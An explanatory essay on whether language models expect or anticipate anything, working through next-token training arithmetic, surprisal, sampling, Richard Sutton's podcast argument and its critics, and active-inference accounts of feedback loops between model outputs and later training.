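# Expectation and anticipation in language models, and the role of feedback

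## How a language model predicts in training and in use

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Developers train a model by having it predict each next word in existing text, comparing its predictions with the actual words, and adjusting it accordingly. People then use the trained model to write new text, usually without this comparison.

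Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a language model expects or anticipates anything, and about whether the missing comparison between prediction and outcome counts against its having expectations, beliefs or understanding. Part of the disagreement is about what these words mean, but much of it depends on mechanical facts that are easy to get wrong, especially which quantities the model computes and which ones another program computes about it.

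### One step of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its context is all the tokens available to it in a session, including its own earlier output. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as just a conditional distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far.

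Today's models compute that distribution with a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Given a context, the network computes temporary internal values, called activations, and uses them to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a made-up vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

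Now take the context "The cat sat on the", and pretend that only three tokens could follow. The model gives "mat" 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1. The text in the training collection has "sofa". (Nothing needs to happen in the world for this answer to arrive. The training program holds the whole text from the start, and the network's computation at this position simply has no access to the later tokens.) The program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came:

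loss = −ln 0.3 = 1.20

The loss would have been 0.51 if the text had continued with "mat" and 2.30 if it had continued with "roof". Only the probability of the actual token enters the loss. The probabilities of the other tokens affect it indirectly, since all the probabilities must add up to 1.

The loss is a single number, and a single number doesn't show which way to move the scores. For that the program needs the slope of the loss with respect to each score. Write z for a score. Putting softmax into the loss gives

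loss = ln(exp z(mat) + exp z(sofa) + exp z(roof)) − z(sofa)

and differentiating with respect to any one score leaves something very simple: the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the token that came.

| Token | Probability | Target | Error on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mat | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

A positive error means that the score was too high. An algorithm called backpropagation carries these errors back through the network to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If training could change the three scores directly, by subtracting half of each error from its score, the probabilities would become 0.46 for "mat", 0.44 for "sofa" and 0.10 for "roof", and the loss on "sofa" would fall from 1.20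 to 0.82. Real training changes the weights instead, in much smaller steps, and averages the loss over many tokens before each step.

The training procedure does not classify predictions as correct or incorrect. If the next token had been "mat", which the model gave the highest probability, the errors would have been −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, and the weights would still have changed. Only a probability of 1 on the right token would leave the weights unchanged.

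At the next position, the program supplies "The cat sat on the sofa" as the context, whatever word the model had predicted. Jurafsky and Martin explain that engineers use the term teacher forcing for always giving the model the true preceding text instead of its own best guess. So during pre-training, the first stage of training, the model's outputs don't affect what text it receives next. Developers repeat this step across enormous collections of text, such as Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens.

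### Surprisal and prediction error

The quantity −ln p is also called surprisal, which is different from prediction error. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute the surprisal of any text, whether or not the model uses the result. In the sense that matters to the debate, a prediction error is a difference between what a system predicted and what occurred, and the system itself must receive and use that difference.

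During training, a model that gives "sofa" a probability of 0.3 has a surprisal of 1.20 for that token, and the corresponding errors in its scores change its weights. Evaluation also measures surprisal but leaves the weights unchanged. An evaluator runs a finished model over text it never trained on, averages the surprisals, and raises e to that average to get the perplexity. For the single token "sofa", the perplexity would be 1 divided by 0.3, or 3.3. Jurafsky and Martin write that a better model will be "less surprised" by the test text, meaning that it assigns the text a higher probability.

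During training, the network outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and separate code looks up the true token, computes the loss and changes the weights. Together, the network and this code receive and use a prediction error. It is less clear whether the network alone does, because the error changes its weights but may never appear in its activations. Writers who say that models learn from prediction error and writers who deny that models ever receive one may have different systems in mind.

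### The same model producing text

When a trained model is in use, or deployed, its weights normally stay fixed. Given the same context as in the example, "The cat sat on the", the model computes the same three probabilities. There is now no text to supply the next token, so the software samples one, drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws "mat", that token joins the context and the model computes a new distribution from "The cat sat on the mat". This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the text.

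This loop produces no error, because there is no true token to compare with "mat". If the software had drawn "roof", the surprisal would have been 2.30, making the draw unlikely but not mistaken. The draw happens outside the network, and whoever runs the model can adjust it with a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "mat" rises from 0.6 to 0.78, and at temperatures near zero the software picks "mat" almost every time. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights or the context.

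The sampled token cannot serve as the missing answer. Suppose a developer ran the training step on the model's own samples, which are "mat" with probability 0.6, "sofa" with 0.3 and "roof" with 0.1. The errors on the three scores would be −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1 with "mat" as the target, +0.6, −0.7 and +0.1 with "sofa", and +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9 with "roof". Weighted by how often each token is drawn, the errors on each score add up to zero, so any single draw would change the scores, but the average change would be zero. A model's unfiltered samples therefore carry no information about whether its probabilities were any good. That information has to come from something else that selects among the samples or responds to them.

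Training and use also differ in the history a model predicts from. With teacher forcing, the training loss measures one step at a time from a true history, while a deployed model builds on its own earlier samples. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) measures how much the error can differ between these two cases, using a simple series of numbers rather than language. Each number in the series is 0.9 times the one before, plus random noise. The predictor had a mean squared error of 0.998 one step ahead, which is about as low as the noise allows, and the error stays at that level indefinitely if the predictor receives the true history at every step. When the same predictor ran for sixteen steps on its own outputs, the error reached 5.10 because the noise from all sixteen steps had accumulated, not because the predictor fit the series poorly. Computing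 that error required the real series for comparison, and a chatbot's reply has no equivalent.

### Reading a user's message

A language model can predict the next token in text it reads as well as in text it produces. Suppose a user types "The cat sat on the sofa". The network's activations at the second "the" are enough to compute a distribution over the next token, with 0.6 on "mat". The user's actual next token is already in the context, so an observer could compare the two as in training and calculate the same surprisal of 1.20, but the ordinary procedure doesn't include this comparison.

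The software also usually skips the scores for all but the last token of a prompt. The programmer raulchen, proposing a change to code that runs the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, notes that only the last token's scores are needed to begin the reply. Vocabularies typically run from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, so a 1,000-token message could produce as many as 128 million scores, nearly all of them unused. The proposed change would omit the unused scores unless someone requests the probabilities of the prompt. *Reducing memory usage*, a change to Hugging Face's widely used software library, likewise removes what its title describes as "useless logits computation" during generation (logits are the scores). *Additional Outputs*, by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes an option, off by default, that returns the scores for a user's prompt, for example to measure how likely the prompt was.

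This shows that no program outside the network computes an error on the user's words, and that no weight changes because of them. A mismatch may still leave a trace inside the network. The activations at "sofa" depend on the activations at earlier positions, so the network has the information to make its own comparison, but only experiments on its internals can show whether it does.

### Three things a model might predict

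So far, "prediction" has meant a probability for the next token. In arguments about language models, people switch between using the word for predictions of the next token of a text, the model's own next output, and an event in the world. A claim that is true of one kind of prediction can be false of the others.

In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token of a text that someone else has written, and training scores each prediction against the token that actually follows. A user's message is also text that someone else has written, and the model can predict it in the same way, although ordinary software never checks those predictions.

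When a model generates text, the software draws the next token from the model's own distribution. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, the software will draw it six times in ten on average at a temperature of 1. As a forecast of the next token, the distribution can't fail, and it is hard to see what success would mean either. Some writers hold that a produced token is an act and not a prediction. Predicting later tokens is less trivial. The last word of the current sentence depends on draws the software hasn't made yet, and the model's current activations may or may not contain information about it. Each draw also adds new information. Andreas imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to draw "sentient". A plausible continuation then has to fit an author who believes in sentient vegetables, although the model began with no commitment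 to any such author.

Predicting text is also different from predicting an event in the world. In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3, a model from an earlier generation, continued a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted the two would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and added that this was incorrect. The probabilities behind "ball" and "first" concerned how a text about such a person would continue, so their quality did not depend on any real ball falling. A model can be right to give a false sentence a high probability, for example when it is predicting what a mistaken author will write.

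This doesn't rule out that a model also has states about bowling balls, and predicting text about the world well may require them. But we would need separate evidence for such states, and events in the world would confirm or refute them. When a chatbot writes that it will rain in Lisbon tomorrow, it finishes sampling in a fraction of a second, a day before the outcome is known, and the model usually gets no feedback about whether it rained.

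### Where feedback can still enter

"As a rule" allows for exceptions. Feedback is information about how a prediction or output turned out that reaches the system and can change it. It can reach the system in several ways.

Post-training is the later stage that shapes a model's answers. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, people usually label one of two possible replies as accepted and the other as rejected, and a training method based on reward makes the accepted kind more likely. This feedback changes the model's weights and also what its probabilities mean. After pre-training, a probability of 0.6 for "mat" is an estimate of how often "mat" comes next in similar text. After post-training, it is partly the result of what the raters liked. In *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, the neuroscientist Brette (2026) objects to theories of the brain that don't separate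 predicting from wanting. A person who takes an umbrella wants to be dry, but predicts both being dry with the umbrella and being wet without it. A post-trained model's probabilities can cause a similar confusion, because either the patterns in the training text or the raters' preferences can make a token likely.

Feedback can also arrive in the context, as when a user replies "No, it was on the sofa", a weather service returns a reading, or a program that the model wrote returns an error message. This text changes the model's activations, and therefore its later output, but not its weights. Jurafsky and Martin use the term "in-context learning" for improvement of this kind.

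The third way for feedback to reach the model is later retraining. Developers can continue training on new text with the same loss as before, and that text may include old conversations. Training would then compare the model's prediction with the user's "sofa" for the first time, perhaps months after the user typed it. Models can also learn from users more quickly, but this has gone badly before. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after its launch in 2016 because it had begun to post racial slurs, some of which users appeared to have taught it on purpose.

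### Four things "expectation" may require

Psychologists had trouble with this vocabulary well before language models existed. Bubic, von Cramon and Schubotz (2010), in *Prediction, Cognition and the Brain*, complain that researchers use "anticipation", "expectation", "prediction" and "preparation" interchangeably, and they propose definitions to distinguish them. *The origins of time*, a review of brain studies in infants, reports the same confusion and offers slightly different definitions.

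In an example from Bubic and colleagues, a person watches the numbers 1 and 2 alternate on a screen and soon expects a 2 after every 1. The expectation is the representation of the coming 2. Anticipatory processing is the activity that this representation sets off in sensory and motor areas before the 2 appears. If the next number doesn't match the expectation, the person may update what they know.

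That sequence suggests four criteria someone might require before agreeing that a system expects something. They help sort the debate but are not an established taxonomy. Bubic and colleagues use "expectation" only for the representation and treat the rest as what the brain does with it.

- Content: the state is about something to come. For the cat example, is the 0.6 about the word that will follow, or does it merely correlate with it?
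- Preparation: the state shapes present processing or behaviour. Does anything in the model get ready for "mat" before it comes, beyond the final probability?
- Registration: the system compares what comes with what it predicted. Does "sofa" count as unexpected for the model, or only for an onlooker with a calculator?
- Revision: the system changes as a result. Is "sofa" more probable the next time, in this conversation or in later ones?

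Content and preparation do not always occur together. A volunteer who foresees a payment at the end of an experiment has an expectation with content, but Bubic and colleagues note that such long-range expectations need not activate any sensory or motor area in advance. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, show something like the reverse. An internal clock loosens their chromosome shortly before dawn, so that their genes are ready for the light. Brette counts this as anticipation, because the cell exploits a regularity, but doubts that it requires a prediction. Saying that the chromosome "predicts" dawn would be like saying that low pressure predicts rain, when the meteorologist does the predicting. Much of the argument over content in language models is about whether the 0.6 probability on "mat" is more like the low pressure or the meteorologist's prediction.

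A system can register an error without revising anything in response. Bubic and colleagues report that the brain can detect an error irrelevant to the current task and then ignore it. They also describe an experiment in which a rare but predictable tone registered as a violation at an early stage of hearing and as an expected event at a higher one, so whether the brain registers a violation can depend on which stage is examined. Language models raise the opposite problem of revision without clear registration. A training step on "sofa" changes the model's weights, but the training program compares the prediction with the actual word. This is enough for someone who requires only that a system improve after its errors, but not for someone who requires the system to detect them itself.

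## The view that a prediction must be tested against what happens next

On one view, a system predicts an event only if it can detect when the event proves it wrong and change in response. A deployed language model ordinarily receives no error signal, so on this view it predicts nothing about what will happen to it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, argues for this view from his field, in which systems learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. A group of researchers that includes the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark argues for a similar view from active inference, a theory of how organisms perceive and act.

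### Sutton's argument

Sutton made his case in Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that a system able to continue trillions of tokens of internet text must have built a model of the world. Sutton disagreed. He said that people have models of the world and language models mimic people, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also denied that a chatbot predicts how its user will respond. He said it has "no prediction in the substantive sense" because the user's response won't surprise it and it won't change in response.

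The argument comes out in pieces over several answers. Put together, it has four premises:

1. To predict an event in the substantive sense, a system must be open to surprise by it.
2. Surprise involves change. An event that leaves a system exactly as it was did not surprise it.
3. A deployed language model doesn't change when something unexpected happens, such as an unlikely reply from a user.
4. The model's next-token probabilities can't fill the gap, because the next token is what the model should say and not what the world will return.

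If all four are true, a deployed model has no substantive prediction of what will happen next.

By Sutton's standard, a user's word surprises a model only if it changes the model in some way afterwards. This differs from surprisal, which measures how improbable the word was. The standard also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model could match the frequencies of users' replies perfectly and still fail if no reply could ever change it.

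Sutton also makes a broader argument, which is easy to confuse with this one. He says a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say, and no feedback could show whether it said the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. He concludes that what a model learns from text isn't even prior knowledge, because a prior is a first guess at some truth and here there is no truth to guess at.

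That complaint is about whether an action is good, while the four premises are about whether a prediction is true. A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature and corrects itself every morning meets Sutton's standard for predicting, even though it has no influence on the weather and no goal in his sense. Sutton calls modelling the world the simpler case, because you predict and then see what happens. That simpler case is the one that matters for whether language models expect anything.

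### What a tested prediction looks like

Sutton bases his standard on systems that already meet it. In his view, an intelligent system senses, acts and receives reward continually throughout its life. It learns what will follow from its actions within that same stream of events, so it can check its knowledge against the stream at any time, without a separate training phase.

Temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton invented, does this checking one step at a time. Take chess, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The system has a value function, which assigns each position an estimate of the reward still to come. With these rewards, that estimate is the chance of winning. The system could wait until the end of the game to find out how good the estimate was, but by then it would be hard to tell which of forty moves had mattered. Temporal-difference learning corrects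 the estimate after every move instead, by looking at the next position:

error = reward + discount × value of the next state − value of the present state

A "state" here is a position on the board. The discount is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less, except at 1, where later rewards count in full.

Suppose the current position has a value of 0.5. The system captures a piece. The game isn't over, so the reward is 0, but the new position has a value of 0.8. The error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The system moves the old value part of the way towards the new one, so with a step size of 0.1, the value of the earlier position becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.53. In Sutton's description, the rise in the estimate also immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture.

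Suppose the opponent replies with a strong move, and the value drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The error is −0.4, so the system lowers its value for the earlier position from 0.8 to 0.76. When the game ends there is no next state, so the system uses the result instead, and a win (worth 1) from a position valued at 0.9 gives an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The system receives an error at every step and changes because of it, which Sutton thinks language models do not do.

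This standard is less demanding than the phrase "ground truth" suggests, because a later guess made with more information can count as a test of an earlier one before anyone knows who will win. In the first step of the example, the 0.8 that corrected the 0.5 was also an estimate, produced by the same value function. Only the reward and the new position came from outside that function.

The value function is only one of four parts of the system Sutton describes. The others are a policy that selects actions, a perception component that represents the current situation, and a transition model that represents what will follow from each action. The transition model is the closest counterpart to a language model's prediction of a user's reply. It learns from everything the system senses, of which reward is a small part. To meet Sutton's standard for predicting users' replies, a language model would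 therefore need to compare its probabilities with the replies and change accordingly, but it wouldn't need a reward.

Pre-training already compares predictions with what comes next and uses the errors to change the weights. It differs from temporal-difference learning in where the target comes from and when it arrives.

| | Temporal-difference learning | Pre-training | Ordinary deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
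| What the prediction meets | The reward and state that follow an action | The next token of a text by someone else | Nothing, by default |
| Do the system's outputs affect what comes next? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does an error change the system? | Yes | Yes | There is no error |

Sutton objects that a language model is never corrected for its errors while its outputs affect what comes next. The model is corrected during one stage, but its outputs only have effects during another, when its errors are not corrected.

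### Patel's replies and Sutton's answers

Patel's most direct reply was that if you ask a model what it anticipates a user might say, it will have a prediction, which is what Sutton says is missing. Sutton granted that the model would answer the question well but returned to his requirement of surprise. Of the four criteria for expectation, Patel's example showed content, while Sutton was asking for registration and revision. The example is also a little weak because the model computes its written answer about users separately from the probabilities it would assign to a user's actual words, and the two might not agree.

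Patel then disputed the premise that a deployed model doesn't change, saying that models do adjust within a context. A model working on a maths problem may write out an approach, notice that it is the wrong one, and start again. Sutton mostly repeated his claim that the models aren't surprised by what happens next and make no changes because of it. He had some reason to reject Patel's example, since the model was responding only to its own text. A correction from the user would be a better example because it comes from outside the model.

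Such cases refute the premise if temporary changes in activations count, but not if only changes in weights do. Later in the interview, when Patel described everything a new employee learns about a company and its clients, Sutton remarked that in a continually learning system this information "just goes into the weights". He cares about this because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, and that people become useful in a job by learning about the particular part of the world they work in.

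That's a good reason to want lasting changes, but it doesn't show that surprise requires them. A person who can't form new memories can still be startled when a magician makes a ball vanish, and can look for it up the magician's sleeve, even if they retain nothing of the episode by evening. If that person was surprised, then Sutton's argument needs the stronger claim that models don't revise their expectations even within a conversation, which experiments can test.

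Patel's third reply was that next-token prediction is a prediction of what comes next, followed by an update on the surprise. He was disputing the premise that the next token is an action. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response.

Patel was right about pre-training and Sutton about deployment, but Sutton didn't keep to one stage either. Less than a minute later, Patel proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal, and Sutton objected that it doesn't change the world, because predicting the tokens that come at you doesn't influence them. That is true of pre-training but false of deployment. Sutton's case against language models treats the next token both as something the model does to the world and as something that comes to the model regardless, but it can't be both in the same stage.

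Even for deployment alone, the premise is also incomplete, because it covers only the tokens of the model's own reply. The user's next message comes from outside the model, and the same network can assign probabilities to its tokens. But nothing uses the result, so the argument again depends on the premise about change.

When the two men later discussed how children learn, Patel compared a model early in training, which guesses a token and finds a different one, with a child who tries to say a word and gets it wrong. Sutton replied that the model learns from something that "will never be available during its normal life", because nobody gives a mature system examples of the right action. He added that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without examples to copy. When Patel brought up school, Sutton withdrew the "never" but said formal schooling was an exception, too rare in nature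 to base a theory on.

Sutton said in the same exchange that animals do have examples of one thing following another, and that learning to predict from these is among their most basic kinds of learning. A text is also a series of things following one another, so by that description pre-training looks a lot like prediction learning, and it becomes imitation only when developers use the predicted tokens as actions. Sutton could answer that the text records other people's experience and the model takes no part in it. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns whose events the model learns from and doesn't show that the model wasn't predicting them.

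There is also no sharp line between predicting what a person would say and predicting what will happen. A page of hourly temperatures records both what somebody typed and what the weather was, so a model that learns to continue such pages well has learned something about how temperatures change through the day.

Patel argued that the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof and that they are "in some way given that goal". But he put mathematics in a separate category, closer to planning than to learning about the world, because the consequences of assumptions can be computed while facts about the physical world have to be learned. So his claim that there is no right thing to say applies better to a model that has only been pre-trained than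 to one that developers have also rewarded for correct answers.

### Later criticisms

Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) begins with the strongest case he can make for Sutton. Developers use most of a model's computing power to run it in deployment, where it learns nothing. Even in training, it takes in the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. People write the training text and build the problem sets used in later reinforcement learning, so the model learns hardly anything from its own exploration.

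Patel's main objection is that Sutton treats differences of degree as opposites. He writes that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the model's reward depends on how well it predicted the true token.

The mathematics supports the comparison. On average, a reward for matching one token moves the model's scores in the same direction as imitation does, only more slowly. In the earlier example, the model gave probabilities of 0.6 to "mat", 0.3 to "sofa" and 0.1 to "roof", and the true token was "sofa". If the model draws one token and gets a reward of 1 for matching the text and 0 otherwise, its average reward is 0.3, the probability it gave to "sofa". The slope of that average with respect to the three scores is −0.18 for "mat", +0.21 for "sofa" and −0.03 for "roof". These values are 0.3 times the pushes from pre-training,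 which are −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1.

This gives Patel limited support, because one-token episodes remove the feature Sutton cares about. A reinforcement learner's action normally changes what it meets next, but under teacher forcing a model's guess doesn't. Patel largely accepts this, and agrees that the true token shows what a human was likely to say and isn't ground truth in Sutton's sense. He asks instead whether imitating people helps a model learn from ground truth later, and he thinks it obviously does. Developers could not have trained a model from scratch to win Olympiad gold by reward alone, because without a reasonable starting point it would almost never have earned any reward. Patel could be entirely right about what imitation is good for without refuting any of the four premises.

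Two of Patel's other points address the premises. He says that people who refuse to call a language model's representations a "world model" are defining the term by the process they think is needed to build one, rather than by what it can do. The same objection applies to defining prediction so that only a system under continual correction can do it. Patel concedes that nobody specifically trains the models to predict how their actions will affect the world. He also says that models already show something like continual learning within their context windows, which again challenges the premise that they don't change. He wouldn't be surprised if developers could extend this over longer periods, for example by giving a model a tool to start its own further training.

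Patel presents that last idea as a guess, and he concedes much to Sutton. When developers reward a model only for the final outcome, it learns on the order of one bit from an episode that may be tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas an animal learns from everything it senses along the way. The obvious remedy would be to train on every token the model observes, but researchers have told Patel that the naive version doesn't work well. He also lists the lack of continual learning among the "genuine basic gaps" that Sutton identifies.

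The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to suppose that a continually learning system might turn out better, but objected that Sutton uses words in ways that match neither their definitions nor their common use. He saw the argument as a form of essentialism, in which language models can never do X because they lack Y, regardless of evidence that they do X and often have Y. His objection is to the definition in the opening premises. It fits Sutton's remarks about goals and intelligence fairly well. It fits his remarks about surprise less well, because there Sutton named an observable condition, that the system changes when something unexpected happens. If a model does change, that would be evidence against his conclusion.

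Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* offered another reply in February 2026, arguing that people who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Predictive coding, a leading theory in neuroscience, holds that brains learn by predicting the next piece of sensory data and adjusting their synapses when they get it wrong, yet nobody concludes that a person doing arithmetic is only predicting sensations. This is a good answer to Sutton's claim that a system trained to predict what people say can't have a model of the world, but it doesn't address his point about change. Predictive coding describes a brain that constantly updates itself, whereas a deployed model's weights stay fixed.

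### Active inference and free energy

Reward is central to Sutton's account. Active inference does without it and explains both perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error. Researchers can therefore use the theory to ask questions about language models without settling whether the models have goals.

According to active inference, an organism embodies a generative model, a set of probabilistic beliefs about how its surroundings cause what it senses. To stay alive, it has to keep its sensations within the range that is normal for its kind, which the theory describes as keeping surprisal low. But calculating the surprisal of a sensation means adding up the probabilities of everything that might have caused it, which is usually impossible. *The fetus/infant*, a paper that applies the theory to mothers and babies, explains that living systems are supposed to minimise variational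 free energy instead, which is an upper bound on surprisal that they can compute.

Write o for what the organism senses, s for a possible cause, and q(s) for how strongly the organism currently believes in that cause. Then

free energy = sum over s of q(s) × ln[q(s) / p(o, s)] = −ln p(o) + D

Here p(o, s) is the probability that the generative model assigns to the cause and the sensation occurring together. The term −ln p(o) is the surprisal. D measures how far the organism's current beliefs are from the ones Bayes' rule prescribes after it senses o. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal, and the two are equal when the current beliefs match the prescribed ones exactly.

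For example, a woman indoors hears pattering on the window. Beforehand, she gave rain a probability of 0.3. She thinks pattering has a probability of 0.9 if it is raining and 0.1 if it isn't. The overall probability of pattering is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, which gives a surprisal of 1.08. If she keeps her belief in rain at 0.3, her free energy is 1.64. If she raises it to 0.79, as Bayes' rule requires, her free energy falls to 1.08, the lowest value she can reach by changing her belief.

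She can still change what she senses next. Suppose she goes out, and her model gives feeling dry a probability of 0.95 and feeling wet 0.05. Feeling wet has a surprisal of 3.00. Opening an umbrella brings back the dry feeling, which has a surprisal of 0.05. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, which applies active inference to society, describes perception and action as the two ways to reduce error. Perception updates beliefs to fit the sensations, while action changes the surroundings to fit the expectations.

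Oddly, the theory represents the woman's wish to stay dry in this example as a high probability of being dry. Brette objects to this mixing of wanting and predicting. In active inference, an organism acts to fulfil its expectations, but "expectation" here already includes preference, so a language model that lacked such expectations might lack only the preference.

Language models fit one half of this picture very closely. Training them doesn't require the upper bound. The vocabulary is finite and softmax gives every token in it a probability, so the training program can compute each token's surprisal exactly and lower it directly. The theory's supporters disagree about how well language models fit the other half, which is action.

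### Why acting might be necessary

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues contrast organisms with what they call passive AI. They argue that brains and generative AI systems both use generative models but acquire them in fundamentally different ways. An organism's model has to control its body well enough to keep it alive, so it must capture what the organism will sense as a result of its actions. This lets the organism intervene in the world and constantly test its best models. They consider this testing essential to developing genuine understanding. According to the article's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning* (2024), purposive interaction also provides a "sense of mattering" on which later knowledge rests.

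This view links action and prediction more closely than the everyday idea of trying something and seeing what happens. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025) points out that almost every sensation follows an action, such as an eye movement, so predicting what you will see depends on where you are about to look. *A tale of two densities* puts this more formally. What an organism senses depends on its actions, and its actions depend on its inferences, so the generative model works as a control system as well as a description of the surroundings.

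Acting might teach something that watching can't, because a passive learner can absorb any number of correlations and still not know what would happen if it intervened. Someone who only watches a street will find that open umbrellas and wet pavements go together, but can't tell from this alone whether umbrellas make pavements wet. They could find out by opening an umbrella on a dry day.

Text complicates the argument because so much of it reports other people's interventions. A repair manual explains what happens when you loosen a particular screw, and a laboratory report describes what happened when somebody heated the sample. A language model gets the results of a huge number of experiments this way, but during pre-training it can't choose an experiment to resolve its own uncertainty. Passive learning therefore seems to be a real handicap for discovering causes, but it doesn't follow that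 a system without its own experiments can't understand them. People also learn a good deal about causes from reading.

Pezzulo and colleagues set a different standard from Sutton's. A robot that learned by acting for ten years before its makers froze its weights would have tested its model in the way they require, but by Sutton's standard it would now predict nothing unless temporary changes count. A language model that continually updates its weights on a news feed it can't influence could be surprised daily in Sutton's sense, but it would still be a passive learner. Missing feedback during deployment therefore matters directly for Sutton's standard, while Pezzulo and colleagues' standard depends mainly on how the system got its model.

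### A missing loop, or a missing ability

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) reply directly to Pezzulo and colleagues in *Predictive Minds*. They accept active inference but reject the conclusion that language models fall outside it. They say the difference is mostly one of degree, and argue that it may largely disappear as a model's actions and observations become more tightly connected.

Kulveit and colleagues compare perception in organisms to training in language models. In both cases a system receives input, predicts it, and changes to reduce the error. If active inference is right that this objective is enough to produce complex representations of the world, then language models should develop them too, because language reflects the world. But the analogy has a limit, since on their account a language model has no fixed point of view. It is like a person who has only ever sensed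 overheard conversation, which switches every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. If someone exclaims that heretics must die, the listener can't tell whether the subject is medieval history, a fantasy novel or a video game. To predict the next words, the listener has to keep all of these possibilities open, and the imaginary worlds seem as real as the actual one. The researchers think this explains some of the false statements that models present as fact, and that we should expect such errors.

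Kulveit and colleagues say that models already act. In active inference, a boundary called a Markov blanket separates a system from its surroundings. It consists of sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and action states, which carry it outwards. The paper classifies a model's outputs as action states and each token as a micro-action. People publish the text on web pages, carry out plans that a chatbot suggested, pass its output to other software, and change their views because of what they read. Some of these effects end up in text on the internet, which developers use to train later models. So there is a causal path from a model's outputs back to its inputs, and it doesn't require the model to have a physical body.

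On this account, language models mostly lack the ability to perceive the effects of their actions. An organism constantly perceives and acts at the same time. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and little information about the previous generation's effects fed back into training, so the loop between action and perception was open, or at best extremely slow.

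A deployed model's own output returns to it as input like any other. Kulveit and colleagues also compare this to a person who can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences, as sometimes happens in a psychiatric condition called delusion of control. A patient with this delusion may lift an arm and feel that some external force lifted it. The comparison highlights that the model does receive an input after each action, but that input is the action itself. If the model outputs "mat", the returning token doesn't show how the word affected the reader.

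The likeness is only partial. A patient has a false experience of who moved the arm, but a model that can't tell its own text from the user's doesn't necessarily have a false belief about either. Chat software also usually marks which parts of a conversation came from the user and which from the model, though the network may not use these marks. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that distinguishing the model's own text from the user's might reduce false statements.

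Calling a language model an active inference system is a stronger claim in one sense of the term than in another. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* notes that writers use it both for a particular architecture and for a general theory of agency, often without saying which. The general theory describes persisting systems as if they minimised free energy. So many things fit that description that it isn't very informative to say a language model does. In the narrower sense, a system would have to use its predictions to select actions according to what it would sense afterwards. A causal path from chatbot replies to web pages to next year's training data doesn't show that any model does this. Kulveit and colleagues have a good case that models aren't sealed off from the world, but a weaker one that a model's outputs are actions in the sense that matters to Pezzulo and colleagues, who meant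 interventions that test the agent's own model.

### Three ways to close the loop

Partial feedback loops already existed in 2023. A model could learn from its context, look things up on the web, or receive rewards in training for its own outputs. Kulveit and colleagues consider these loops minimal because none of them feeds the effects of a model's actions in deployment back into its training. They foresee three ways those effects could reach training, ordered from the loosest loop to the tightest.

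The loosest feedback loop runs through the internet. Suppose a chatbot advises a gardener to plant beans in March. The gardener posts the advice on a website, and developers later include the page in the training text for the next model. A new model trained only on the old one's advice learns just what the old one tended to say, because a model's unfiltered samples don't test its probabilities. The training text reflects what happened to the beans only if people pass on the advice that worked or add a comment saying that frost killed the plants.

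Developers can also train later versions of the same model on conversations they collect. The gardener may come back in April and write that the beans are dead. It might still take months for a model to be trained on that conversation, but the training would connect the advice with the outcome more directly, because both are in one text and nobody has to publish the result.

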